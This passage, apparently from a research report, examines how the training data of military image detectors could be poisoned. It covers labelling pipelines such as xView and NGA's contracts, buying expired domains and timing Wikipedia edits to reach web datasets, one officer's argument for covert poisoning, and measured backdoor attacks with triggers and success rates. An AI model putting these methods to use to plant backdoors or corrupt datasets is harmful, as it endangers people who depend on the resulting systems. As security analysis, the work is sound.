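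The images came from DigitalGlobe's WorldView-3 satellite. Each pixel covers about 30 centimetres of ground, so the smallest objects in the dataset, around three metres long, are about ten pixels across. The raw images went through three standard corrections. Atmospheric correction reduces the effect of haze, orthorectification shifts the pixels so that the picture fits a map, and pan-sharpening combines a sharp greyscale image with a coarser colour one. All three recalculate pixel values, so a difference between the final picture and the raw sensor reading is normal and not a sign of tampering. Whoever runs the software could also make other changes.

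The xView team chose locations by taking the coordinates of mines, ports, airfields and similar sites from open-source databases. They checked by eye that each site contained relevant objects and cut the imagery into one-kilometre squares. Somebody who could edit one of those databases might have influenced which places appeared in xView, but not how those places looked in the images.

What Lam and colleagues call a "private crowd" did the labelling. Its members all worked at a single facility, received training and could message the dataset team with questions. Each person labelled one general category, such as trucks, and could use the general name when unsure of the exact type. The labellers took turns reviewing one another's work, and supervisors looked for duplicates, invalid labels and unfinished squares. Experts, including professional imagery analysts, then labelled six squares from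 each of four batches and compared their labels with the crowd's. A batch passed if the crowd's labels reached a precision of 0.75 and a recall of 0.95. The team sent difficult squares to Tomnod, a separate crowdsourcing platform, so some labels came from outside the facility.

This is a thorough guard against carelessness but a much weaker one against sabotage. The experts labelled 24 squares out of more than 1,400, or less than 2%. If someone had falsified labels in 1% of the squares, a random sample of 24 would have included at least one of those squares only about a fifth of the time (1 − 0.99²⁴ ≈ 0.21). Even then, the batch might have passed, because a precision of 0.75 allows a quarter of the boxes to be wrong.

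xView's classes are also very uneven in size. *Evaluation and Analysis of Deep Neural Transformers and Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025), which used xView as a benchmark, reports hundreds of thousands of examples in the most common class and fewer than 1,000 in the rarest. Fifty false labels would be 0.005% of the dataset but more than 5% of the rarest class. A poisoning rate calculated over all of xView could look negligible even if one class were seriously compromised.

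Researchers have fine-tuned and tested many detectors on xView, but there seems to be no public information on whether any armed force has fielded a model trained on it.

### The agency's own imagery and labels

NGA has since opened a much larger collection to developers. According to NGA, its Unclassified Data Lake holds 1.4 million images from sources including the satellite companies Planet, BlackSky, Capella and ICEYE. More than 200 users from government, industry and universities can build and train models on it. The guide does not name any model trained this way or say whether users can add their own images and labels.

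Some labels come from NGA analysts, who already record what they see in a structured form. The agency's web page *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* lists aims that include converting these observations into labels more effectively and exploring synthetic labelling. The analysts' labels are probably among the most reliable available, though decoys can fool trained analysts too.

The agency also pays a contractor to label images, under a programme called Sequoia. In September 2024, NGA (2024) asked for bids on a contract worth up to $708 million, partly to support Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for finding objects in drone video and other imagery. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then the agency's director, called it the largest request of its kind in the US government and said that labelling was key to telling friend from foe, according to Breaking Defense's *NGA slates $700M for AI data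 labeling; launches standard model push* (2024). NGA's *Contract Announcements* records the award on 25 September 2025 to Enabled Intelligence, which also sells labelled drone footage from Ukraine. Washington Technology's *Enabled Intelligence books $708M data labeling contract* (2025) reports that the contract has a three-year base period and a four-year option, and that other agencies can buy through it. Actual spending may be far below the $708 million ceiling.

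Newsroom America reported that the company had 150 employees in Virginia by October 2026, though they may not all be labellers. *Enabled Intelligence, Seekr Expand AI Data Labeling for NGA* (Edwards, 2026) reports that a subcontractor, Seekr, will build AI agents to speed up labelling and quality checks while preserving the company's accuracy standard of 95%. The report doesn't define accuracy. If it means the share of correct labels, one label in twenty could be wrong. At that rate, honest mistakes scattered over many classes would probably do little damage, but the same number of false labels concentrated on one vehicle could be an attack. In the experiment with handwritten digits described earlier, manipulating 5% of the images was enough to implant a backdoor. If the same underlying model suggests labels and checks them, it may well miss its own errors.

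Only some of the agency's requirements for suppliers are public. Its accreditation pilot evaluates "the methodology and robustness of a program's model development and test procedures" (NGA, 2024). According to its capabilities guide, there are four levels, which depend on how a model will be used and how autonomously it acts. In 2026 the agency invited companies to put their models through a 90-day version of the process, and accreditation could help them win contracts, according to ISS Tracker's *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence* (2026). That July, the agency admitted only US persons and companies to a supplier briefing on its planned AI contracts (NGA, 2026).

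None of these statements contains a rule about where training images must come from, but NGA may still have one. It posted the full Sequoia request on a classified website, and detailed requirements could well be there.

The rules for outside developers matter more as the agency buys more finished analysis. Its deputy director, Brett Markham, said it increasingly buys data and analytics from private companies instead of building systems itself, according to Executive Gov. The company may then choose the training data, and the agency sees mainly the results. *NRO, NGA & Space Force ISR Turf War Explained* (Collins, 2026) describes a dispute between NGA, the National Reconnaissance Office and the Space Force over who has the authority to buy commercial surveillance products, so it may be unclear which of them sets the conditions.

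### Crowd workers and Project Maven

Maven began in 2017, and Google worked on its first phase. A Google spokesperson told Fortune (2018) that the company's technology flagged images for people to review and was "for non-offensive uses only". Google needed labelled images to train the technology, and got some of them from people who did not know what they were working on.

The Intercept (2019) reported, based on leaked emails, that Google sent raw images to the crowdsourcing company CrowdFlower, later renamed Figure Eight, in October 2017. Over the following month, engineers improved the instructions as results came in. The workers identified things such as buildings and trees so that the software could learn to tell them apart. The Intercept calls the pictures satellite images but also says they came from wide-area motion imagery. NGA's guide lists this type of imagery under airborne sensors,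 so an aircraft may have taken the pictures.

Will Pleskow, an account executive at Figure Eight, confirmed the company's part in Maven and said the workers did not know they were working for Google or the military. He described this as normal, since most customers stay anonymous. The platform had many users in Venezuela, Indonesia and Russia as well as the United States. The report does not give the Maven workers' locations, so it does not establish that anyone in Russia labelled the images.

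Anonymity both lowers and raises the risk of sabotage. Workers who don't know the customer can't easily single out a Pentagon job, although an aerial view of a town might lead some of them to guess. But the customer also has little chance to vet anonymous workers. Platforms can reduce the risk by giving the same image to several workers and comparing their answers. The Intercept does not describe what checks Figure Eight used, and it reports no deliberate mislabelling.

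It also isn't known how long the arrangement lasted or whether any model in service learned from these labels. When asked whether crowd workers were still contributing, Google referred the question to Figure Eight, which did not answer. After employee protests, Google announced that it would not renew its Maven work, and NGA took over the programme's geospatial side in January 2023. It is not public whether everyone who labels under Sequoia works in Virginia, though a contract with one Virginia company looks more controlled than an anonymous global crowd.

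Elsewhere, people still label overhead images without knowing what the labels are for. Global Voices' *‘I hope this isn’t for weapons’* (2025) describes a labelling company in Bulgaria that recruited Fatma, a 21-year-old Syrian asylum seeker, in a refugee camp. She marked out areas in satellite images. The article does not connect her project to a military customer.

### Who controls the picture, the description and the label

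An image usually comes with a description, such as a caption, a log entry or a record of when and where a satellite took it. The description affects whether a developer finds and selects the image, and it may influence the label. The table compares the drone and citizen sources from the previous section with the web and satellite sources in this one.

| Source | Pixels | Description | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
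| Drone crews and citizens | The person filming; archive staff | The operator's log entry or the citizen's report | Volunteers, contractors and the models that assist them |
| Open web | Whoever posts the image; the site that hosts it | Whoever writes the caption or page | The dataset's maker, or the caption's author if a model learns from captions |
| Commercial satellites | The satellite company and anyone who processes the image | The company's record of time, place and sensor | Agency analysts, contractors or crowd workers |

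The web is the only source where a stranger can supply the image, the information that accompanies it and its labels. Such a person can post an altered photograph, describe it falsely or publish a finished dataset with boxes drawn around the objects. The difficulty is getting anyone to use this material. Changing a commercial satellite image or its accompanying information requires an insider or a break-in at the company. Outsiders have most often had legitimate access to satellite imagery during labelling. Decoys are a risk for web images, public datasets and satellite imagery alike.

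Images also move from one type of source to another. The satellite pictures in Zhousidun began as commercial or government imagery, appeared on Google Earth, and were then captured in screenshots. A screenshot lacks the satellite company's original record of the sensor, date and processing. If someone had retouched a screenshot before uploading it to Roboflow, a developer who downloaded it would have had to trace the original image before checking it against that record.

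## How much of a dataset an outsider can change

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examines how an outsider could get manipulated images into a training set, a step that poisoning experiments usually assume has already happened. The team studied ten public datasets of web images and found a way to do this in all of them. Their measurements are still the best evidence on outside access, although they cover general datasets and not military ones.

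### Web addresses that change hands

Many of the largest image datasets contain web addresses instead of images. LAION-400M, for example, lists some 400 million addresses, each with a caption taken from the page where the picture appeared. Copyright, privacy and storage costs discourage the makers from distributing the pictures, so each user runs a program that visits the addresses and saves whatever it finds. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson et al., 2025) reports that CommonPool, a newer list of 12.8 billion images and captions, works the same way.

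A web address depends on a rented domain name. If the owner stops paying, anybody can rent the name and put different pictures at the old addresses. The dataset's list of addresses and captions stays the same, but anyone who uses it after that downloads the new owner's pictures with the old captions. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the dataset's makers and its later users see different content. The new owner cannot rewrite the captions or add addresses, but the list is public, so an attacker can look for domains whose pictures already have a useful word in their captions.

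To measure the exposure, the team looked up every domain name in the ten datasets in May and again in August 2022, each time from two data centres. They counted a domain as expired only if all four lookups found no record of it. They then checked which expired domains were for sale, leaving out those that speculators held, and ranked them by images per dollar. The table gives some of the results. The image counts in the last column are rough conversions of the team's percentages, which are minimums.

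| Dataset | Released | Images listed | On expired domains | Controllable for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2.3 billion | 0.29% | 0.01%, or 230,000 images |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | 1.51% | 0.10%, or 750,000 images |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | 0.71% | 0.05%, or 200,000 images |
| CC-3M | 2018 | 3.3 million | 1.04% | 0.08%, or 2,600 images |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 100,000 | 4.51% | 0.61%, or 610 images |

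At July 2023 prices, $60 a year would have bought enough domains to control 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M. In a dataset of 400 million images, that is 40,000 images, at about 0.15 cents each. Nobody appears to have counted how many pictures of tanks or warships were on domains for sale, so the share for one military class could be far higher or lower.

Older datasets tend to be more exposed because more of their domains have expired, but a new dataset can contain expired domains too. The team tested COYO-700M on the day of its release and found that they could already have bought expired domains hosting 0.1% of its images for under $1,000. Its makers had taken almost a year to collect the image addresses, and some of the domains had expired in that time.

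An attacker can use this method only if people are still downloading the images. To check, the team bought six expired domains for each dataset and recorded the requests that arrived. They counted a computer as downloading a dataset only if it requested at least 90% of that dataset's images on their domains, and if those images made up at least half of its requests to the domains. By this strict test, they could have poisoned more than 800 downloads in six months. Their server returned an error for every image request, so nobody received a manipulated image. The requests do not show who was downloading or why, including whether any of the downloaders worked for an armed force.

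The team also confirmed that controlling the images alone could be enough. Using a private copy of LAION-400M, they changed the model's answer for six of ten chosen pictures without editing any captions.

The researchers found no sign that anyone had used the method. In CC-3M, for which they had the original pictures, one domain had changed both its owner and its content. The new owner was a speculator who showed advertisements. The search of LAION-400M was much less conclusive, because about 183 million of its images had changed at least slightly within a year and the researchers could inspect only a few thousand of its more than four million domains. A few thousand deliberate replacements would be hard to notice among so many ordinary changes.

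Split-view poisoning does not affect datasets that developers download as finished image files, such as COCO, xView and Zhousidun, so it would not affect a military detector built only from these. The attack matters more for models pretrained on captioned images from the web.

### Edits timed for a snapshot

Anyone can edit Wikipedia, and editors usually undo vandalism within minutes. But developers train on snapshots, complete copies of the site that Wikipedia publishes twice a month. If a bad edit is live when the copying program reaches the article, it stays in that snapshot even if an editor removes it from the site soon afterwards. Carlini and colleagues call this frontrunning.

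The copying programs worked through the articles in a fixed order and at a steady pace, so the team could use earlier snapshots to predict when a program would reach a given article, usually to within about half an hour. They studied 18 months of edits and found that about 32% of reversals took more than an hour. They combined these findings to estimate that 6.5% of malicious edits to the English Wikipedia could have entered a snapshot. For 35 other languages, the estimate ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%.

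The team calculated the 6.5% figure from past edits and never changed an article. The calculation leaves out bans and limits on how fast one person can edit, so nobody could realistically poison that much of the encyclopedia at once. But it also allows only one attempt per article, and a persistent attacker could try again.

The estimate is for text, but some image datasets take many pictures from Wikipedia articles. An editor there can change both a picture and its caption, while the buyer of an expired domain can change only the picture. The team did not measure how long a replacement photograph would stay in an article.

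### Changes since the study

Carlini and colleagues warned the maintainers of all ten datasets. Six now come with file fingerprints, codes calculated from each image that let a user reject a changed file. The team also added an optional check to img2dataset, the program behind roughly three quarters of the requests they had recorded. LAION (2024) confirms that it calculated fingerprints for its five-billion-image dataset because of the study. But users can still skip the check, and three large datasets released after the study's first version had no fingerprints. Researchers at Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the snapshot problem. Carlini and colleagues suggest copying articles in random order or holding each snapshot back for review, but they do not report that Wikimedia has done either.

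*Public Domain 12M* (2024) stores copies of its pictures, partly because other people can change what is behind a web link. This was possible because the dataset includes only pictures understood to be free of copyright. Neither a stored copy nor a fingerprint helps if somebody manipulated the picture before it was first collected.

Nobody seems to have repeated the price survey, so the $60 figure describes the situation in 2023. *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* (2026) provides newer data on how such lists decay. By April 2026, its crawl had tried 372 million addresses from DataComp, the project behind CommonPool. Of these, 76.1% returned a file and 2.9%, nearly 11 million, failed because the domain name was unknown. That is ten times the expired share of LAION-2B-en in 2022, but the figures aren't directly comparable because Carlini's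 team required four failed lookups and the newer crawl did not check whether any of the domains were for sale. The files that did arrive may also differ from the originals.

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) measured how much outside text survives after it enters a source, which the 2023 study did not. Of some 182,000 web pages, 3.4% had visitor comments. When the researchers put test comments into saved copies of those pages, 71.9% survived the conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of the pages that got this far passed the filters for language and quality. The chance that a random page carries a visitor's comment into the training data is therefore 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055, or about 0.13%. Much of the loss comes from pages without comments. For a page that has them, the chance is about 4%. Text in automated advertisements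 could not reach the training data because the crawler never saved it.

Image datasets use different filters, so these percentages do not apply to them, but those filters can also remove much of the data. In the DataComp crawl, only 39.6% of the addresses produced a usable image, mainly because the program rejected small pictures.

Propaganda has entered Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that supplied the image addresses for both LAION-5B and CommonPool. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), an audit by a research group at the Atlantic Council, found about 40,000 English-language pages from the pro-Kremlin Pravda network in the archive in November 2025, compared with 37 a year earlier. The audit covered the text on those pages but not the pictures.

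It also illustrates that a model does not necessarily learn the pages that enter a dataset. The archive held nearly 10,000 pages from another Russian operation, Doppelgänger, but the auditors could not get a large Meta model to reproduce any of them. The same model did complete an article by the Russian state broadcaster RT almost word for word. The crawler saved many pages from a pro-Chinese network as empty pages because it does not run the scripts that loaded their text.

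Several later reports repeat the 2023 findings, which can make the evidence look broader than it is. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US intelligence research programme on backdoors, calls poisoning of web-scale datasets "theoretically feasible and increasingly practical", but its example is the same expired domains. Hershkovitz lists "Wikipedia and LAION Attacks (2023)" among prominent real-world cases. If this refers to the work of Carlini and colleagues, as the date suggests, it is a mistake, because they did not attack Wikipedia or LAION.

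### Six routes compared

Buying domains is only one way to reach a training set. The table compares six broader routes by reasoning about how developers build datasets, because nobody has measured the six side by side.

| Route | What the attacker can alter | What the attacker must know | What dilutes or removes the material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open upload | Pixels, description and label | Which shared collections developers use | Other people's contributions; the developer's selection; fresh labelling |
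| Scraped page | Pixels and description on a page they control; only pixels at an address they take over | Which pages a crawler visits, or which addresses a list contains | Size, duplicate and quality filters; new captions |
| Labelling contractor | Label | Which class matters, and roughly how reviewers check | Several labellers per image; expert checks; fresh labelling |
| Data reseller | Pixels, description and label | What buyers want and what they inspect | Comparison with the original source; mixing with other data |
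| Insider | Potentially everything, including which images are used for testing | Often little beyond what the job requires | Review by a second person; a test set that someone else controls |
| Staged scene | What the camera sees, and through it the description and label | Where a sensor will look, and what a labeller can distinguish | Other angles, sensors and dates; removal of near-identical frames |

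Open uploads face the fewest initial obstacles. *!Imperio, smolVLA* (2026), a study of robot-control models, considers a community dataset of about 22,900 recordings. An attacker would need to contribute about 230 recordings to poison 1% of it. The attack reuses existing video and changes only the accompanying written instruction. It is not known whether it would work on a dataset of that size. Specialised military datasets are far smaller, and 1% of Zhousidun is six pictures. Someone who publishes a whole dataset controls everything in it, but a developer still has to choose to use it.

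An attacker who controls a scraped page can set an image's training caption only if the developer keeps the original one. For the 2026 DataComp crawl, the developers used a model to write new captions. If such a model uses only the image, it removes false captions, much as relabelling defeats a dirty-label attack. Altered pixels would remain, and might even cause the model to write a false caption.

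A labelling contractor's staff normally cannot alter the pictures, but they see the list of classes and can infer a good deal from it about the customer's interests. Each xView labeller worked on one general category, so a saboteur assigned to trucks could have concentrated their false labels on that category.

Resellers can alter more than labellers can, because they may supply the images, descriptions and bounding boxes together. A buyer without access to the original footage cannot tell whether the reseller changed something or passed on another supplier's change. The buyer also can't do much to dilute altered images with clean ones if it bought the product because it had no other pictures of the equipment shown.

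An insider at the developer can get around most of the steps in the table, including the final test if they also help choose its images. Ordinary review is a weak defence if the changes are subtle. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, cite an experiment in which 48 professional annotators inspected images from 16 kinds of attack and missed more than 86% of the poisoned images whose pixels had changed but whose labels were correct.

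A staged scene is a real arrangement of objects or people, set up so that unaltered footage of it is misleading. Suppose an army parks a wooden tank in a field, an enemy drone films it, and an analyst labels it "tank". As with the decoys described earlier, checks on the file cannot expose the deception, because the footage is genuine and only the label is false. The same is true when soldiers raise a flag for a drone over a village they do not hold.

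This is the only route here that an opposing army can use simply by being filmed, without an account, contractor or computer access. But the attacker has very little control. They cannot choose which frames the developer will use, and filming a single decoy for ten minutes yields thousands of nearly identical frames, most of which a sensible developer would discard. If the analyst recognises the decoy and labels it correctly, the attempt backfires by giving the developer a useful example of a fake.

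### Why a closed military archive is different

An outsider who targets a web dataset can read the published list of image addresses, test an attack on their own copy and wait for people to download the altered pictures. They can also check at any time whether their addresses are still listed. None of this works against a closed archive such as the one behind Avengers Labs. Outsiders cannot see which frames it holds or how analysts labelled them. The archive stores the video itself, so nobody can replace a frame by taking over a web address. An outsider who did get something in would probably never find out whether it had been selected.

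So they must either change the scene before the camera records it or work through people with authorised access afterwards. We therefore can't estimate the cost of altering 0.01% of the Avengers frames from the finding that $60 could buy 0.01% of LAION-400M. Altering them might take a few inflatable tanks or years of work to recruit an analyst, and most outsiders may have no workable way to do it.

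Keeping a dataset closed also has disadvantages. Outsiders can inspect a public dataset and sometimes find problems its makers missed. In 2023 a Stanford researcher reported that LAION-5B contained links to suspected child abuse images that LAION's filters had missed. LAION withdrew the dataset and released a cleaned version in 2024. Outsiders can't inspect a closed military archive, so its owner has to pay for a similar review or do without one. Closing the archive also doesn't fully isolate a model from outside data if its developers fine-tune one that somebody else pretrained on web images.

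### The case for poisoning as a covert weapon

Some military writers see these openings as an opportunity. Major Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer, argues in the Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025) that the United States should secretly poison the training data of Chinese and Russian military AI. The Lieber Institute is part of the US Military Academy at West Point, but the article gives Conti's personal views, not Army policy.

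Conti assumes that rival armed forces increasingly rely on AI for reconnaissance and targeting. If American agents could corrupt the training data in peacetime, an enemy drone might later fail to recognise American vehicles. Even a partial success could make enemy commanders distrust their systems and fall back on slower human judgement. Conti believes US law on covert action already allows such operations, provided the president approves them and Congress is notified. He would also apply the principles of the law of armed conflict from the start, for example by targeting only military systems. He admits that a poisoned system might kill civilians and that the enemy could then blame the United States.

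Rivals can try the same attacks on the United States that it can use on them. Conti considers the country "particularly vulnerable due to its reliance on open-source, commercial, or foreign-derived datasets". He warns that a targeting system trained on corrupted pictures might misidentify friendly forces.

The reasoning is coherent but has very little evidence behind it. Conti does not name an American system trained on such data or estimate how much of it the armed forces use. The public record shows that US agencies have bought commercial imagery and outside labelling, but not how much any fielded American model depends on open data. The Lieber Institute article also does not report a poisoning operation by any state or an experiment on a military model. Its historical parallels are the sabotage of codes in the Second World War and the raid that killed Osama bin Laden, which Conti uses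 as a legal precedent for cooperation between agencies.

Conti is also inconsistent about how difficult poisoning is. He describes it as cheap and scalable, yet thinks the surest method is to recruit an engineer who works for the adversary, which he calls the most difficult and riskiest method. The cheap methods that researchers have measured work on public web data, whereas poisoning a military archive would probably require recruiting an insider. He insists that placing agents in this way is "not hypothetical", and cites as support that more than 90% of Chinese AI doctoral students who come to the United States stay there after graduating. This is poor evidence that an agent could reach the data in a Chinese military laboratory, because the people who stay in America don't work in one, although their presence may help American recruiters meet Chinese researchers.

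Conti writes that corrupted training data may statistically increase the likelihood of misidentification, but he rejects the idea that it will "ensure misidentification." How large that increase could be depends on how object detectors respond to poisoned images, which he does not examine.

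## Laboratory attacks on object detectors

Researchers have measured how detectors respond to poisoned images by poisoning the training data themselves.

### BadDet's four attacks

Most of this work builds on *BadDet* (Chan, Dong and colleagues, 2022), which describes four backdoor attacks. The attacker changes some images and labels in a public dataset and releases it, but has no influence on the training. Someone who uploads a finished dataset or resells labelled footage is in a similar position. The trigger is a small chessboard pattern, blended into the image at half strength, and the target class is "person".

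| Attack | Where the trigger goes | What the attacker does to the labels | Poisoning rate | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False object | A random spot | Adds a "person" box around the trigger | 10% | 95–98% |
| One object misnamed | The corner of the object's box | Keeps the box, changes its class to "person" | 30% | 59–88% |
| All objects misnamed | The top-left corner of the image | Keeps all boxes, changes every class to "person" | 30% | 47–76% |
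| Object missed | The corner of the person's box | Deletes the box | 20% | 55–80% |

The success rates cover two detectors, Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3, and two datasets of everyday photographs, COCO and the smaller VOC.

All four errors arise because the training program lowers the loss without checking the labels. In the first attack, the chessboard is labelled "person", so the loss goes up when the detector reports nothing there. The chessboard always looks the same, so it is easy to learn. More than 95% of the false boxes had a confidence above 0.98.

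To make the detector misname an object, the attacker leaves the object's box in place. The localisation loss still falls when the detector finds the object, but the classification loss now falls when it gives the wrong name. The detector finds this harder to learn if a single mark in the corner is meant to change the name of every object, because it must connect each object with a pattern that may be far away.

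When a box is deleted, the loss counts a correct detection as a false alarm, so the detector learns to ignore people who appear with the mark. Clean detectors missed fewer than 5% of the people in the same test, which shows that the chessboard did not hide people simply by covering them.

The disappearance attack needs many examples of the class it is meant to hide. When Chan and colleagues made sheep the target class instead of people, they poisoned only 1% of the images and success fell to 37%. The other three attacks worked about as well with sheep as with people.

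They also tested whether a backdoor survives fine-tuning by training both detectors on poisoned COCO images and then fine-tuning them on clean VOC images. The false-object attack still succeeded 92 to 94% of the time and the disappearance attack 51 to 63% of the time, but the two misnaming attacks succeeded only 14 to 18% of the time. Chan and colleagues explain that making the model detect a false person depends only on the chessboard, while renaming a television also depends on how the model represents televisions, a class the two datasets define differently.

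An armed force that fine-tunes a public model on its own clean footage could therefore inherit some kinds of backdoor. But "person" was a class in both datasets, and the experiment did not test classes that a developer adds only during fine-tuning, such as "tank". Chan and colleagues also inserted all their triggers digitally, although they expect the attacks to work in the physical world.

### TNO's test on military vehicles

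Liezenga and colleagues tried the third attack on military vehicles in the study that introduced their patch-finding tool, AutoDetect. Their dataset, MilCivVeh, is the set of 1,456 public images of cars, trucks and tanks described earlier. Most of the images were taken from the ground, and the vehicles tend to fill much of the frame, so the images look quite different from drone footage.

The team blended a colourful patch into the top-left corner of some training images and relabelled every vehicle in those images as a military truck. They tried nine patch sizes, from 10 to 50 pixels across, in images of 320 by 320 pixels. They then fine-tuned two pretrained detectors, YOLOv3 and the newer YOLOv10, for 30 passes over the data. They tested the detectors on one set of images without patches and another with a patch in every image. The table gives the lowest and highest results across the nine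 sizes.

| Detector | Poisoning rate | Attack success rate | F1 on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 0% | – | 94.2 |
| YOLOv3 | 30% | 17.3–28.9% | 77.4–86.0 |
| YOLOv3 | 40% | 35.0–52.2% | 62.0–75.1 |
| YOLOv10 | 0% | – | 94.9 |
| YOLOv10 | 20% | 5.2–10.0% | 87.9–92.2 |
| YOLOv10 | 30% | 17.3–39.4% | 79.9–86.1 |
| YOLOv10 | 40% | 37.1–49.5% | 64.6–76.7 |

At 30% poisoning, the TNO team's attack on YOLOv3 succeeded at most 28.9% of the time. In BadDet, the same attack on the same detector at the same rate reached 48.5% on COCO and 75.7% on VOC. The comparison is rough because Chan and colleagues counted boxes, while the TNO team counted test samples. The 75.7% may also be a copying error, because BadDet lists the same figure for misnaming single objects with that detector and dataset, even though, according to its text, misnaming all objects always worked less well.

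The highest success rate, 52.2%, came at 40% poisoning with the largest patch. At those settings, YOLOv3's F1 score on clean images fell from 94.2 to 71.5, a drop that a developer with a correctly labelled test set would almost certainly notice. At 20% poisoning the detector stayed more accurate, but the attack on YOLOv10 succeeded at most 10% of the time.

Even these modest rates may have little to do with the patch, since in many cases the detectors misclassified vehicles about as often in images without it. After training on so many cars and tanks labelled "truck", a detector may classify other cars and tanks as trucks whether or not the image contains a patch.

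The results fit this explanation. Averaged over the nine patch sizes, success on YOLOv10 rose steadily with the share of wrong labels, from about 8% at a poisoning rate of 20% to 23% at 30% and 43% at 40%. Success did not increase with patch size, although a bigger patch ought to be easier to learn, and the best result at 30% came from the smallest patch.

Liezenga and colleagues conclude that the wrong labels, not the patch, seem to cause the errors. Yet they also write that military detectors are "indeed vulnerable to the BadDet attack". Their results support the narrower claim that a detector gets worse when hundreds of its training images have wrong labels. It isn't clear that either detector learned a backdoor.

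### Later attacks and physical triggers

Other experiments suggest that the TNO result is not a general limit. As a baseline, *DETOUR* includes almost the same attack on COCO, with a patch in the top-left corner, a poisoning rate of 30% and every object renamed. The detector was DETR, which uses a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. The attack succeeded 85% of the time, and mAP@50 on clean images fell only from 72.2 to 70.5.

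Two differences could explain why this worked so much better than the TNO attack. At a poisoning rate of 30%, the TNO team had at most 437 poisoned images, compared with some 35,000 for COCO. Training programs for YOLO models also commonly stitch four images together to add variety. If the TNO team left that setting on, the corner patch would often have ended up beside correctly labelled vehicles from other images, weakening the association. The only variation Chan and colleagues added was flipping images at random.

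However, the COCO backdoor barely worked when the patch was outside the top-left corner of the image. *DETOUR* reports that average success fell to about 4% when the patch moved across the image in steps of 50 pixels. An army could not rely on such a backdoor, because it cannot control where its mark appears in an enemy drone's picture.

Their own attack gets around this by varying the trigger. They photographed a mug from many angles and pasted it into the training images at different sizes and positions. Average success across the image rose to 83% for the attack that renames every object. But their attacker is a malicious model provider who controls all of the training, and the training program chooses new placements on every pass over the data. Somebody who supplies finished images can vary the placements but cannot change them during training. The attack also used poisoning rates of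 30% for misnaming and 70% for disappearance. The researchers pasted the mug into the test images digitally too, so they did not test how it would look to a camera in poor light or at long range.

Dunnett and colleagues also give the attacker control of training. Their method, BadDet+, adds a penalty to the loss whenever a predicted box overlaps a marked object:

−log(1 − σ(*z* − *τ*))

Here *z* is the model's score for the object's true class, *τ* is a threshold, and σ is a function that converts any number to one between 0 and 1. The penalty is almost zero when the score is far below the threshold and keeps growing as the score rises above it, so training pushes the model to stop reporting the true class. On COCO, detectors trained this way still named about 3% or less of marked objects correctly, compared with 45 to 76% under the original BadDet attack.

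The team then ran tests on photographs of real traffic signs bearing physical triggers. When they trained with the trigger in a fixed position, BadDet+ caused detectors to miss 60 to 85% of the marked signs, depending on the model.

On one detector, YOLOv5, the original BadDet attack was better than BadDet+ at making the detector misname signs. This exception is important because the original attack needs only poisoned data. YOLOv5 gave the false name to 82% of the marked signs in the photographs and still reported the true name for only 22%. With Faster R-CNN, the same attack produced the false name for 94% of the signs but also the true name for 99%, so nearly every marked sign received both names.

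Data poisoning alone can therefore give a YOLO detector a backdoor that works on photographs of real objects. This is the best evidence against treating the TNO result as typical. But the trigger was on the traffic signs themselves, not in the corner of the image, and signs are flat and usually face the camera. A mark on a tank's hull appears to change shape as a drone flies around it, and is sometimes out of view.

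*Untargeted Backdoor Attack Against Object Detection* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier attack that also needs only poisoned data, but at a much lower rate. Luo, Li and colleagues poisoned 5% of COCO by putting a white patch on randomly selected objects and shrinking their boxes to zero width and height. They considered this hard to spot because annotators often miss boxes anyway. The poisoned Faster R-CNN model had an mAP of 10.6 on test images containing the patch, compared with 35.2 for a clean model on the same images. They also stuck printed patches on objects such as scissors and a mobile phone and showed pictures in which the detector missed the objects, but did not report how often this worked.

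Dunnett and colleagues later repeated this attack and counted how many marked objects disappeared. On COCO, 98% disappeared with one detector but only 29% and 44% with two others. The zero-sized boxes had taught the detectors to draw duplicate and stray boxes near the objects, which lowers mAP without hiding the objects. On the photographs of real signs, the success rate ranged from under 1% to 38% when the trigger had a fixed position in training.

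The most convincing test with a real camera is in *CIS-BA* (Zhao, Lang and colleagues, 2025), where the trigger is an arrangement of ordinary objects, a person holding an umbrella overhead, rather than an artificial mark. The attacker can change labels but cannot alter or add images. To find examples, the researchers filtered COCO for images where the top of the person's labelled box lies between the top and bottom of the umbrella's box and the person fits within the umbrella's width. They found 1,779 images, or 1.5% of the dataset, and in these they either relabelled the person as a stop sign or deleted the person's box.

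They then fine-tuned YOLOv3 and YOLOv8 with ordinary settings, and mAP@50 on clean images fell by less than one point. To test the backdoor, they filmed people with umbrellas on an iPhone, producing nine videos with about 17,000 frames. Six videos varied the light, angle and distance, and their average success rate was about 99%. In the other three, the position of the umbrella kept changing, and the averages ranged from 95 to 98%. When the umbrella was in the wrong position, the backdoor still went off in less than 4% of frames on average, but in 11% for one video.

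The test was smaller than the number of frames suggests. It involved only a few people and umbrellas, and at 60 frames per second, consecutive frames are nearly identical. The test is still much better physical evidence than a few photographs of a printed patch.

An attacker who can change only labels resembles the volunteers and contractors who annotate military footage. However, Zhao and colleagues poisoned every image their filter selected. A labeller who handled a tenth of the dataset could falsify only about a tenth of those images, and the detector would learn the correct answer from the rest. The chosen arrangement also has to be common in the dataset already, because a labeller cannot add examples of it.

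### False labels without a trigger image

Mislabelling is simpler still, because the attacker only changes labels and needs no trigger. Khan and Abusaqer repeated their handwritten-digit experiment using small pictures of clothing. One linear classifier lost 5.2 percentage points of accuracy when 5% of the labels were wrong and 6.0 points when 20% were, so mislabelling the first 5% caused most of the loss.

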